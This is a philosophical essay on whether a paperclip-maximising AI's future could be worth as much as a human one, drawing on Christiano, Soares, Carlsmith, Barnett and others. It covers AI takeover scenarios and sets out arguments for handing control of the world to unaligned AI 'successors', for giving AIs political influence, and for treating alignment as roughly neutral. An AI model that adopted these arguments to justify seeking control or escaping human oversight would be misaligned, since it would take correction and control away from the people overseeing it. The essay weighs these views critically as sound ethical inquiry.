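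To continue the example, suppose there was a 10% chance that other life would have filled the region and created a future worth 0.01. Taking this chance away costs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 in expected value, ten times as much as the maximiser's contented minds contribute. The table shows the net effect of having the maximiser instead of leaving the universe alone:

| Welfare of the maximiser's minds (best possible = 1) | No other life possible | 10% chance of other life worth 0.01 |
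|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.0001 | −0.0009 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.001 |
| −0.1 | −0.0001 | −0.0011 |

In this example, a maximiser with contented minds does more good than harm only if the chance of other life worth 0.01 is below 1%. If the chance is higher, the maximiser makes things worse, even though nobody in its universe suffers.

It is very uncertain whether 10% and 0.01 are too high or too low. One commenter argued for discounting later life because it might never arise, might destroy itself or lose control to a maximiser of its own, and might have values hardly better than a paperclipper's. The commenter added that the universe's resources would go to waste during the long wait for it. Another thought alien civilisations would probably have values we could recognise, much as they would have recognisable science, because they would face some of the same problems of cooperation and competition.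 This seems plausible for creatures that evolved in groups, though they could cooperate within their group and still be indifferent to everyone outside it.

The choice may also depend on how likely each future is to last. A participant who preferred an everlasting planet of trilobites to an everlasting paperclipper said they might still choose the paperclipper if it had a 99.99% chance of lasting forever and the trilobites had only a 0.01% chance. In that case, the trilobites' future would have to be about 10,000 times as valuable as the paperclipper's to be the better choice.

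The life that the maximiser displaced might also have been bad. Sotala and Gloor say that a simulation of evolution would repeat the suffering of wild animals, and a new biosphere would repeat it too. Most of these animals' lives might contain more suffering than happiness, and such lives could go on for hundreds of millions of years before a civilisation appeared, if one ever did. Someone who expected this could count displacing such life in the maximiser's favour, but would have the same reason to prefer a universe that stayed empty.

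## What cosmopolitan impartiality asks for

Critics of the optimiser's future mostly judge it by things humans care about, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. A paperclip maximiser would judge it by the number of paperclips. Someone who tries not to favour their own kind may wonder whether they are entitled to prefer the human standard. People make at least three different demands in the name of cosmopolitan impartiality, and only one of them would make a universe of paperclips as good as any other.

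### Beings, goals and origins

*Impartiality between beings* means that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. If a machine can feel pain, an hour of that pain is as bad as an hour of the same pain in a human. *Impartiality between goals* means that no terminal goal is better than any other, so a universe that completely fulfils one goal is as good as one that completely fulfils another. *Impartiality between origins* means that a future is not worse just because machines or aliens made it, or because nobody in it descends from humans.

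Someone can accept impartiality between beings and reject impartiality between goals. Suppose a paperclip maker can suffer, and rust on its clips distresses it. Its distress is a reason to prevent rust, just as a child's grief over a lost toy is a reason to look for the toy. If the maker dies or stops caring, that reason disappears. Even a desire theorist should agree that a heap of clips nobody wants does no one any good. Counting the maker's interests equally therefore doesn't make paperclips good.

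An optimiser might not have interests. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a time machine that performs a random sequence of actions. If the universe doesn't end up full of paperclips, the machine resets time and tries another sequence. The history that survives would contain factories and space probes that seemed to overcome every obstacle, as if a determined agent had planned them. The machine steers the universe very effectively without planning or thinking about anything, so it has no interests for an impartial person to consider.

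Christiano similarly distinguishes being a moral patient from having preferences that it would be good to fulfil. He worries that compassionate people will argue that we should care about an AI's welfare and, without noticing, also argue that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* uses animals to illustrate moral patienthood. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration because they can suffer or have rich mental lives, but hardly anyone concludes that cats should decide what happens to the galaxy.

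Impartiality between origins differs from impartiality between goals. If humans filled one universe with paperclips and machines filled another with friendship and music, someone impartial between origins could prefer the machines' universe because of what it contains, but someone impartial between goals would have to call the two equally good.

The obvious problem with impartiality between goals is that it would make a sadist's ideal universe as good as anyone else's. A defender could limit the principle to goals that harm nobody. A paperclip maximiser in an otherwise lifeless universe would then qualify, and its paperclips would be worth as much as a universe of happy lives. This position is consistent, but the other two kinds of impartiality don't support it, so it needs a separate argument.

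### The charge of prejudice

The economist Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are prominent critics of the idea that human values must keep control of the future. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano said that Soares had not engaged with their position, and summarised it roughly like this:

1. Humans and AIs will probably want different things, and by human standards it would be better if humans got their way.
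2. If we were the AIs, we wouldn't want our makers to keep us as slaves for ever so that their values would win.
3. We have benefited from past changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent.
4. We therefore shouldn't pay huge costs, or try to create a slave society, to make sure that human values win.

This argument is hard to dismiss because it includes the concession that humans would lose something. But its conclusion is about what people may do to keep control, so someone could accept it and still think the AIs' future would be much worse. To show that the two futures are about equally good, a critic would have to add that people prefer human values only because they happen to have them.

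The history of changing values gives this addition some support, though less than it first appears. A commenter on an essay by Christiano pointed out that our lives would horrify a caveman, who would see no caves, campfires or hunting and assume that we were homeless, lonely and starving, when we actually have better shelter and more food. Much of what looks like a change in values is a better way of pursuing old ones, and a universe of paperclips isn't a better way of pursuing shelter or company. But some values really have changed, and people who approve of those changes can't consistently say that every change is a loss.

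The critique of speciesism makes the charge of prejudice more directly. Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for it, argues that giving human interests more weight than the similar interests of other animals is a bias like racism or sexism. He says that pain is pain, whatever creature feels it. According to BioEdge (2025), the philosopher Shelly Kagan asks what the argument is for calling the opposite view a mere prejudice. He also thinks it would be hard to find anything except intuition to support drawing the moral line at the capacity to feel. Kagan himself gives extra importance to beings that could have become persons, a view the bioethicist David DeGrazia disputes.

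Singer's argument, even if it is right, applies only to beings with interests. It would be wrong to ignore a machine's suffering because the machine isn't human, or to think less of a joyful civilisation because it runs on silicon. But paperclips have no interests, so it isn't speciesist to think them worthless.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to align humans with their interests. He finds no completely satisfactory way for them to have done this, even from the ants' own point of view. Ants could not have imagined most of what humans can do, and humans may be equally unable to imagine the best things open to their successors. This is a good reason not to fix today's values for ever. But if the ants had been about to create paperclip maximisers instead of humans, stopping them would have been sensible, whatever the ants' limitations.

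Hanson and Sutton's side can object that using paperclips as the example prejudges the issue. In Christiano's summary of their view, such examples weaken the case for respecting AIs only because they unrealistically assume that AIs will make something sterile and dull. A reader of another discussion complained that paperclips are a sort of anti-art, like bank statements, and that a machine devoted to music would be easier to tolerate. Both complaints are fair warnings against treating every AI as a paperclip maximiser, but they give no reason to think better of a machine whose only goal really is to make paperclips.

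### Wanting a strange future

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they don't want the future to look like the present. Soares hopes that human values will mature, and that people will befriend machines with new kinds of desires and joys and meet aliens who change people's idea of what is good. He would count it as a win if strange minds had fun in ways he could barely understand.

But this wish is itself a value, and a mind can be very intelligent without having it. Soares illustrates this with two of his preferences about ice cream. He likes vanilla more than chocolate, and it wouldn't matter if an AI didn't share that preference. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever satisfies them. An AI without this second preference has no reason to leave room for anyone else's pleasures. Wishing an alien ant-queen well doesn't make her wish people well in return.

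Respect for other ways of life is a weak reason to welcome a paperclip maximiser, because the maximiser doesn't share that respect and would use up the matter that other ways of life need. A cosmopolitan who gave it the universe would help create a future with less variety than almost any other. Some people concerned with AI safety also argue that human values are a better guide to impartial value than randomly chosen goals, since many humans at least try to take others into account.

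Soares's argument may not persuade someone who doesn't want a varied future. One of his readers, a self-described "human-centric carbon chauvinist" (someone who favours humans and carbon-based life), asked why their selfish desires should matter less than their generous ones. Another suspected that wanting varied experiences to spread is like preferring chocolate, only a few levels more abstract. Soares can accept that both preferences are only human values. He is addressing people who already want a generous, varied future, and to persuade them he only needs to show that the maximiser wouldn't provide one.

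A harder objection is that Soares doesn't treat all evolved species alike. He guesses that if a random alien species controlled the future according to its considered wishes, the result would be much better than an empty universe. But he tentatively thinks it would be orders of magnitude worse than a future in which humans developed freely but never built superintelligence, partly because he is unsure how many advanced species feel anything. He puts the probability that many do at roughly 25% to 33%, and sees about a one in four chance that his reasoning contains a huge mistake.

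Soares uses a species' origin as evidence of what its future would contain. If he learned that a particular species was conscious and kind, he would have reason to change his estimate. This differs from prejudice against aliens, which would mean marking a species' future down simply because its members weren't human, even after learning everything about it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how easily generosity towards others arises. Yudkowsky thinks it depends on accidents of human history, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and our habit of understanding other people by imagining how we would feel. Christiano is unconvinced, because a long list of causes in one species doesn't show that other kinds of mind couldn't develop generosity in another way. He may be right about AIs in general, but a maximiser whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such generosity,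 because if it did, it would have a different goal.

### Loyalty to humanity

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans without claiming that they have any special importance in the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant, and that humans matter more to us. In ordinary moral thought, for example, when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware those people are.

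He argues that this differs from racism. When racists have to justify themselves, they usually invent further reasons, such as differences in intelligence. People who favour humans don't normally do this, because "it's a human being" is already a reason for them. If they point to language or culture instead, they still have to explain why those abilities matter more than the astonishing variety of insects. They can say only that they value language and culture, just as they value being human.

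In Williams's main example, benevolent aliens arrive on Earth. They have long experience of running peaceful societies and have found that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Perhaps they conclude, after a fair study of our history, that this part of the universe would be better without us. Someone committed to judging everything impartially might have to side with them. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

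Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, has replied that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. He adds that species membership is arbitrary, and asks us to imagine discovering that half of all people are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that "human being" is an everyday idea, not a genetic one. In that sense, the silicon people would be human. Grau's answer makes Williams's view more plausible, but also more inclusive. If the idea includes silicon people, it may one day include machines that live among us as friends and neighbours, though it would hardly include a paperclip maximiser.

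Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Anyone who did this for even a few seconds, he says, would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer should take in happiness as well. Grau thinks that no sane and decent person could bear so much suffering, whatever joy came with it. That may be true, but someone who can't bear to watch an operation may still know that the patient is better off for it. The nightmare is a good reason not to live as if one were the observer, but a weaker reason to reject the observer's judgement about which of two worlds is better.

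Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, compare loyalty to humanity with the partiality that common-sense morality allows people to show towards their families, friends and countries. They note that Williams suggested the idea without fully developing it. Such loyalty can justify choosing the human-shaped future, but it can't show that the optimiser's future is worth less. A mother may save her own child first without believing that her child's life is worth more than another's. Likewise, someone may defend humanity against the aliens while admitting that the aliens' future would be just as good.

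Loyalty to our species can also lead us to choose the wrong future. Suppose we had to choose between humans who want to fill the universe with paperclips and intelligent octopuses who want to fill it with music and friendship. Loyalty would favour the humans, but Soares's reasons favour the octopuses. I suspect most people would also favour the octopuses if they imagined the two universes with no personal stake in either.

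### Worth with and without moral facts

Whether the two futures could have "comparable worth" also depends on what makes a claim about worth true. Moral realists think some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, so for them the claim that the optimiser's future is nearly as good as a human-shaped one is true or false for everybody. Humans could be badly mistaken about it, which makes the charge of prejudice serious. But a realist would also need a reason to think that paperclips are in fact valuable, or that all goals are equally good, and the possibility of human error doesn't provide one.

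Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind. On one common version of the view, worth depends on the values of whoever is judging, perhaps after long reflection. The scores then need a label saying whose they are, as in this invented example:

| Standard | Human-shaped future | Optimiser's future |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.001 |
| Paperclip maximiser's | 0.001 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5005 | 0.5005 |

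Someone has to decide which standards go into the average, so it is less impartial than it looks. Adding a goal of having no paperclips would lower the optimiser's score, while adding a goal of having as much bent wire as possible would raise it. The possible goals are endless, so the result depends on which ones people include. Including only the goals of beings that exist, or that can suffer, may be sensible, but it is still a moral choice.

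The absence of a cosmic ranking would not make joy and paperclips equally good, though people sometimes reason that it would, because two things can tie only if there is a ranking. Williams identifies a similar muddle in the feeling that human life is absurd because it has no cosmic importance, which confuses failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. An anti-realist can prefer joy wholeheartedly and act on that preference without supposing that a cosmic ranking supports it.

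The two views differ about whether the maximiser is making a mistake. Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already moves them. Grau explains that this leaves a large role for imagination, and that people can come to care about things they had ignored. But if a maximiser cares only about paperclips, reasoning about the facts may never give it a reason to spare an orchestra. Savulescu thinks that the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they want, so on his view the maximiser has reasons that it ignores. Grau points out that even if Savulescu is right, one of those reasons might be a reason for humans to care about humanity, so realism alone wouldn't refute Williams.

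### Tolerance for paperclip makers

People may owe a paperclip maximiser ("Clippy") something even if its goal is worthless. Carlsmith says people should be "nicer than Clippy" and give some weight to what others want, but he doesn't think this should settle every moral question. A morality based only on satisfying preferences would require satisfying those of sadists too, and it would be hard to apply to agents who don't exist yet.

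To show what niceness involves, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend nearly all their money on paperclips and stack boxes of them neatly in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, just as it does stamp collectors and fans of noise music. Carlsmith would call a wish to stop them a meddling preference, which is a preference about what others do with things that are properly theirs. Most theories of what makes the world good are meddling in this sense, because they assess the whole world, including what people keep in their own gardens.

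The sect then grows richer and larger, entirely by fair means, until it is set to control most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a safe and very large space of their own, and nobody suffers. Carlsmith thinks that turning almost everything within reach into paperclips would still be a catastrophic waste. But if it were wrong at all, it would be a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their land. Distant galaxies don't belong to humanity, so the dispute is more like a race between two countries to settle empty territory. People may use force against an attacker and may compete with the sect for the empty galaxies, but they shouldn't attack it just to get its matter.

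By these standards, a peaceful paperclip maker could claim quite a lot:

- its life, and freedom from slavery and oppression;
- resources of its own to turn into paperclips;
- help on its own terms when this takes little effort;
- some influence over the society it shares with others.

The optimiser couldn't claim anyone else's body or home, and it couldn't torture minds in its own territory, just as a parent may not abuse a child at home.

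The claim to influence challenges one of Yudkowsky's own proposals. He once suggested that a sufficiently trustworthy AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, as far as their wishes agreed. He included all living humans, partly for reasons of fairness. Carlsmith asks what should happen if AIs that are moral patients already live among us when someone decides whose wishes count. He thinks they should plausibly have a say, because excluding them for not being human would be speciesism, and if having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans.

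It is difficult to decide how much influence a machine should have if it can copy itself. If every individual had equal influence, and a paperclip maker ran a trillion copies of itself alongside eight billion humans, the copies would have more than 99% of the influence. A fair arrangement would need some limit, perhaps by giving a share to each group or by counting copies made after the agreement as one voter. These limits would treat digital minds differently from children, who don't have to share one vote with their parents, but without a limit, impartiality between beings would give the most influence to whoever could copy themselves fastest.

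The sect respects other people's boundaries for their own sake, but a real maximiser would respect them only while breaking them led to fewer clips. It might keep the peace with rivals of similar strength, and Carlsmith thinks tolerance could have practical benefits during such a period. But the maximiser would take everything once it could do so safely. People would then be justified in defending themselves as they would against any other attacker, and in taking reasonable precautions beforehand.

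Those precautions may harm the maximiser if it is a moral patient. Confining a person for life or rewriting their deepest desires would be a terrible wrong, and these are among the obvious ways to make a maximiser safe. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that the dangers of creating threatening AIs and of mistreating AIs interact, making it extremely difficult to avoid both. Not creating such an agent avoids this conflict, and Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky's main advice is not to create AI moral patients with different values until people are much more prepared.

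Carlsmith is open to showing some tolerance even to agents that aren't conscious. He is unsure that the concept of consciousness will survive closer examination, and he imagines aliens who deny humans any moral standing because human minds lack some feature the aliens prize. Cooperation is another reason for tolerance, since people can benefit from a bargain whether or not the other party feels anything. Still, resources given to a machine with no inner life may benefit nobody. Little would be lost by giving it one garden, but a galaxy could have supported trillions of happy lives.

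Writers also disagree about what helping such an agent would mean. Soares says he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish about friendship. Carlsmith objects to that kind of improvement. Christiano thinks most people would ask whoever they were trying to help whether they wanted such a change, and try something else if the answer was no. On this view, helping a paperclip maker would mean giving it some wire without changing its goal.

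Tolerance doesn't guarantee a good future. Carlsmith warns that a society could respect every property right and pass every law democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it. If people want these things to last, some of those with power have to care about them and preserve them.

### Handing the world to a successor

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked when people should be happy to let an unaligned AI control the future. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, and a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and the aligned AI's future scores 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. He asks whether we would appreciate how the successor used the other stars and galaxies,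 and mostly sets aside what happens on Earth.

Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do, much as parents are happy when their children choose lives of their own. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. We could imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some equivalent of profit, instead of our children among the stars making their own strange kind of art. It isn't obvious that this would be valuable in itself, though it might be. He adds that engineers will be able to design AIs to attract sympathy, so an automated PepsiCo might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted its moral worth would seem monstrous.

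Christiano also disagrees with the view that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. One of his reasons is the golden rule, which he applies to people who can never repay him and, in principle, to aliens. Humans happen to have reached this point first, and they could use that advantage to stop any alien mind from ever taking over. But if doing so carried a serious risk of extinction, a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over control. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we do, though he admits that it almost certainly wouldn't.

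His second argument starts from a plan that he describes as implausible:

1. Simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Wait until that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours.
3. Show its members the real world and give them control of it.

They would run on computers, so they might think about a thousand times as fast as we do and have little to fear from ecological disasters. If every civilisation in the universe gave up its own world in this way, each would gain control of someone else's. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better than every civilisation taking a 10% risk of extinction.

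The trouble is that selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and accept another as well. Christiano's solution is to test the simulated civilisation first, and hand over only if it would have done the same in our position. An example with 100 civilisations shows how much this matters. Suppose that half are willing to hand over and half are not, and that any civilisation that builds its own AI has a 10% chance of going extinct. The table shows how many worlds each group can expect to control, depending on what the willing half does:

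| What the willing civilisations do | Worlds the willing control | Worlds the unwilling control | Empty worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build their own AIs | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Hand over to anyone | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to the willing | 50 | 45 | 5 |

If people willing to hand over control do so without a test, they lose nearly half of what they would otherwise have had. With a perfect test, they do better than they would by gambling.

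Christiano also argues that a civilisation can't be sure it isn't the simulated one. If somebody is testing it, its willingness to hand over control may get it out of the simulation, so even a purely self-interested civilisation might have a reason to be generous. This depends on whether the testers can tell real generosity from a convincing act.

The plan would be extremely hard to carry out. If only one civilisation in ten passes the test, the search takes about ten times as much computing. A perfect simulation would also have to include any simulations that the other civilisation ran, so control could pass only to civilisations that used less computing power. Predictions that need less computing avoid this problem but may be wrong. Commenters disagreed about whether humans could predict alien politics at all. Christiano calls the plan "completely insane" and a hopelessly impractical way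 to make an AI. He uses it to argue that some unaligned successors would be good, and probably many, if tiny details such as the size of their planet make no moral difference.

He guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value lost by building one. He thought that further reflection might move this estimate to 0% or above 90%. He would prefer an aligned AI even if a probably good successor were available, because an aligned AI would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible.

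### Whether a simple optimiser could qualify

A commenter on the essay distinguished two ways a successor could be good. A *directly good successor* uses this universe in ways that are good by our values. An *indirectly good successor* may do nothing valuable here, but handing it control is part of a pattern in which other civilisations give control to aligned AIs elsewhere. Christiano found the distinction sensible and was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind.

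A paperclip maximiser fails the direct test on almost any human standard. In the earlier example where a few of its minds were content, its future scored 0.0001, and a good successor needs more than 0.9. One commenter said the maximiser wasn't so bad, because it would flourish and leave a permanent mark on the universe, and suggested that its future could be 99% of the way from extinction to human flourishing. A score of 0.99 would pass, but the maximiser would have to be the sort of being whose flourishing matters that much. If it isn't, a mark that nobody will ever see seems unlikely to add enough value for it to pass.

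Other simple goals could do better. If classical utilitarianism is true, a machine that filled the universe with real hedonium would pass easily. Another commenter objected that any directly good successor is an aligned one, since its future fits our values. But it need not be aligned in Christiano's sense, which requires trying to do what its operators want. The hedonium machine might take no interest in what they want and still produce a future that some of them would think ideal.

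The paperclip maximiser has a better chance of being indirectly good, because two sides can strike a bargain without wanting the same thing. Suppose a civilisation on a distant planet values only paperclips and faces the same gamble as we do. If each would hand its world to the other, humans get a whole world there instead of a 90% chance of keeping this one, and the paperclip civilisation makes the same gain here. The paperclip civilisation only has to reason that its choice is linked to the choices of others like it, so that refusing to hand over its world would mean fewer paperclips across all worlds.

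Even then, the exchange is fair only if there are enough paperclip civilisations to give worlds in return. Suppose that for every thousand human-like civilisations that would give their worlds to paperclip makers, only one paperclip civilisation can give up a world. The thousand would together get one world back, or 0.001 each, far less than the 0.9 they gave up. Civilisations that evolved among rivals and had to cooperate may be common, but a species that values only paperclips is probably very rare. A maximiser that came from a programming mistake has no home world to offer. It could promise to reciprocate, but it would make that promise whenever this led to more paperclips, and the people who accepted would never see whether anyone elsewhere had kept it.

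## Comparison with the future humans would probably make

Preventing an AI takeover leaves humans in charge, but it doesn't bring about the ideal human future. What humans do with the universe may include waste, cruelty and mistakes that nobody ever corrects. The ideal is still a useful target because it shows how much there is to gain. But for deciding how hard to work against a takeover, the relevant comparison is between the optimiser's future and the one humans would probably make.

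Suppose the optimiser's future scores 0.0001, as in the earlier example of a maximiser with a few contented minds. If humans would otherwise achieve the ideal, preventing the takeover gains 0.9999. If they would probably reach only 0.01, it gains 0.0099, about a hundredth as much. A reform that raised the human future from 0.01 to 0.02 would then do slightly more good than preventing a takeover that was certain to happen. MacAskill (2025) draws a similar contrast in *Introducing Better Futures*. He writes that the prevailing approach is to avoid futures of roughly zero value, which misaligned AI takeover is one way to cause. He wants people also to improve the futures in which humanity survives, since these could still fall far short of what is possible.

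### Barnett's case for neutrality

Barnett doubts that total utilitarians have much reason to prefer the human future at all. His argument compares aligned AIs, which share human preferences, with unaligned ones, which don't:

1. Total utilitarianism counts wellbeing, or satisfied preferences, wherever they occur. It gives no extra weight to human preferences, so getting AIs to share them has no value in itself.
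2. Unaligned AIs are about as likely to be conscious as aligned ones. Developers would probably train both in similar ways, and in either future the consciousness of AI workers would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were more efficient.
3. Aligned AIs are not clearly more likely to fill the universe with happy beings, because few of the humans whose preferences they share want to do that.
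4. Aligning AIs therefore doesn't clearly increase the total amount of good, and its value may be roughly neutral.

Barnett supports the third premise with examples of what people want. Humans mostly bring conscious beings into existence for some other purpose, as when they raise animals for meat. Most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals that live there. Falling birth rates worry many governments, but Barnett knows of none that has proposed the radical measures a strict total utilitarian might recommend. He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families.

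An unaligned AI might lack some of these attachments. If it didn't care about wilderness, it could build data centres on protected land and run enormous numbers of conscious minds in them. Unaligned AIs might also be more numerous than humans and each have less wealth, and a total utilitarian could prefer a huge population with modest lives to a small one with luxurious lives.

Barnett calls the value of alignment very uncertain on this view and "plausibly approximately neutral", and in the discussion that followed he put the chance that alignment is harmful at more than 30%. His conclusion still challenges a common argument about extinction. An asteroid that kills everyone may leave the universe without any civilisation, whereas unaligned AIs that kill everyone would leave an AI civilisation behind, so a total utilitarian can't assume that the two losses are equally large.

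### The human species and people alive today

Barnett reaches very different conclusions on two other moral views. Some people want the human species to survive, apart from any benefit to individual humans. For them, alignment is clearly valuable, and so is delaying AI if it poses any serious risk of extinction. Barnett says they might accept a 100-year delay to a cure for ageing, and the billions of deaths it would cause, to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. He rejects this view as a form of speciesism.

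The other view gives priority to people who are alive now or will be soon. Alignment is even more clearly valuable on this view, because AIs that shared these people's preferences would protect them and make them richer. But if AI were delayed, many of them would die of old age before they could benefit. Barnett thinks that delay would probably harm them on balance if the risk of extinction were below about one in three, although he thinks a short pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer.

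The figure of one in three comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, and it depends heavily on how much people gain from extra wealth. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, enough growth can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster than that, welfare approaches a ceiling however rich people become, and they should accept only much smaller risks. Longer lives can justify large risks even when extra wealth can't, because they add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away.

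Barnett finds total utilitarianism and concern for present people the most compelling of the three views. He therefore supports alignment work, but mainly for the sake of people alive today. His claim of rough neutrality applies only to total utilitarianism.

### Deliberate and accidental good

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Barnett had paid too little attention to people who set out to do good. Like Christiano, Greenblatt expects nearly all the value of the future to come from deliberate efforts to create it. He therefore compares civilisations mainly by how much each would spend on good lives for their own sake, and thinks it hardly matters which economy has happier workers.

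Suppose that humans devote 1% of their resources to creating as much good as possible, and do it perfectly. This alone gives the human future a score of 0.01. If the optimiser produces 0.0001 by accident, the human future is 100 times as good. The next table varies the shares and assumes that both civilisations also produce 0.0001 as a side effect of everything else they do:

| Human share spent on optimised good | Other civilisation's share | Value of the human future | Value of the other future | Ratio |
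|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | About 100 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0101 | 0.0201 | About 0.5 |

Barnett disputes both shares. He thinks the human share could be very small and that unaligned AIs' share might be as large or larger. But a paperclip maximiser's share is zero, because it spends resources only on what leads to more clips. In that case, Barnett's conclusion depends entirely on how little good humans would do.

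He would need to be almost certain that humans would spend hardly any of their resources on optimised good. If there is only a 10% chance that they spend 1%, and otherwise they spend nothing, the expected value of the human future is about 0.0011, which is still 11 times the value of the maximiser's future. Most of that expected value comes from the 10% chance.

Barnett also replies that selfish spending produces value. If someone uses a share of the universe to give themselves extremely intense happiness, a total utilitarian should count that happiness as much as happiness created out of kindness. This seems right, but it makes the human future more valuable. People often buy things to enjoy them, whereas a paperclip maximiser uses its resources to make paperclips, which can't enjoy anything. Greenblatt adds that selfish people probably wouldn't produce much happiness on a cosmic scale.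 There are only about 10 billion of them, and unless they want to create others, most of the universe would have nobody in it to be happy.

### How much good humans would do

Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect future humans to be more altruistic than people are today. Humans may live for millions of years, become much more intelligent and take advice from minds wiser than their own. He expects their preferences to change far more over the next ten million years than they have over the last two thousand, which would make present behaviour a poor guide. The richest people already devote a large fraction of their wealth to what they call altruism. He also expects careful reflection to bring people into closer agreement, though he isn't very confident of this.

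A minority of altruists might also end up with most of the resources. In one of Greenblatt's examples, 10% of people, weighted by wealth, reflect on their moral views and want to do as much good as possible, while the other 90% mainly compete for status. The status seekers might spend their money on scarce things, such as land on Earth or the most beautiful stars. They would have little use for ordinary galaxies, so the altruists could buy those cheaply and use them to create good lives.

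This trade works only if status seekers don't want ordinary galaxies. If owning more of them than one's neighbours became fashionable, the price would rise. Greenblatt accepts that this might happen, although he thinks people are unlikely to show off computing power. The altruists might also disagree about what is good. He guesses that even two groups who both wanted to create good experiences could each consider the other's efforts less than a hundredth as valuable as their own.

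Suppose that ten equally rich groups of altruists control 90% of all resources, and that each values what the others create at 1% of what it creates itself. By any one group's standard, the future is worth

0.09 + (0.81 × 0.01) ≈ 0.098.

The disagreement loses about nine tenths of the value, but the result is still almost a thousand times better than the maximiser's future, which has a value of 0.0001. As with the narrow targets in "No Easy Eutopia", a future can fall far short of the ideal and still be far better than the maximiser's.

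Others are much less optimistic about human altruism. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, notes that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they ought to give away most of their money, rarely change their behaviour. The blogger compares three possible worlds. An optimal world follows the correct moral values, a compromise world follows a reasonable mixture of different values, and an unguided world, like ours, has no moral aim. The blogger guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the optimal world's value, and the unguided world less than 10% of the compromise world's. The unguided world, which the blogger expects if humans keep control, would then have less than 1% of the optimal world's value.

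The human future could even score below zero. Bentham's Bulldog worries that humans might ignore the interests of digital minds or spread factory farming through the galaxy. If humans used 10% of their resources to run workers whose lives were a tenth as bad as the best possible lives are good, the loss would be 0.01. This would cancel out all the good from the 1% used for optimised lives, and slightly more suffering would make the human future worse than an empty universe. This version of Barnett's comparison is the most threatening to the human side because it relies on ordinary human cruelty and indifference and needs no generous assumptions about machines.

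### Whether other minds would want the same things

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to Barnett with a simple model. Suppose a million different sets of values are compatible with human moral concepts. Human society holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and gives them equal weight, so yours gets one thousandth of the total. Now suppose an unaligned AI picks 1,000 of the million at random and also weights them equally. Yours has a one in 1,000 chance of being picked, and would then get one thousandth of the weight, so its expected weight is one millionth. In this model, replacing the existing mixture of values with a random one cuts the expected weight of your values by a factor of 1,000.

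Barnett answered that this argument applies to human children too. Each generation has somewhat different values from the last, and utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural movement 500 or 1,000 years ago. Someone who fears that AIs will abandon their values should perhaps also fear that their own descendants will. Shah replied that he does worry about this, but less, since future humans will share far more of his background than unaligned AIs will. His reply is convincing because parents, schools and human nature all influence a new generation's values, so those values are not a random draw from a million possibilities.

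The two also disagree about how easily other minds would become utilitarians. Barnett thinks that creating many good experiences is a fairly simple goal, which all sorts of conscious beings might come to on their own. Shah suspects that humans became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and that present training methods may not give AIs any of these. When Barnett said that AIs might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, Shah replied that they might equally lack the intuitions that support it.

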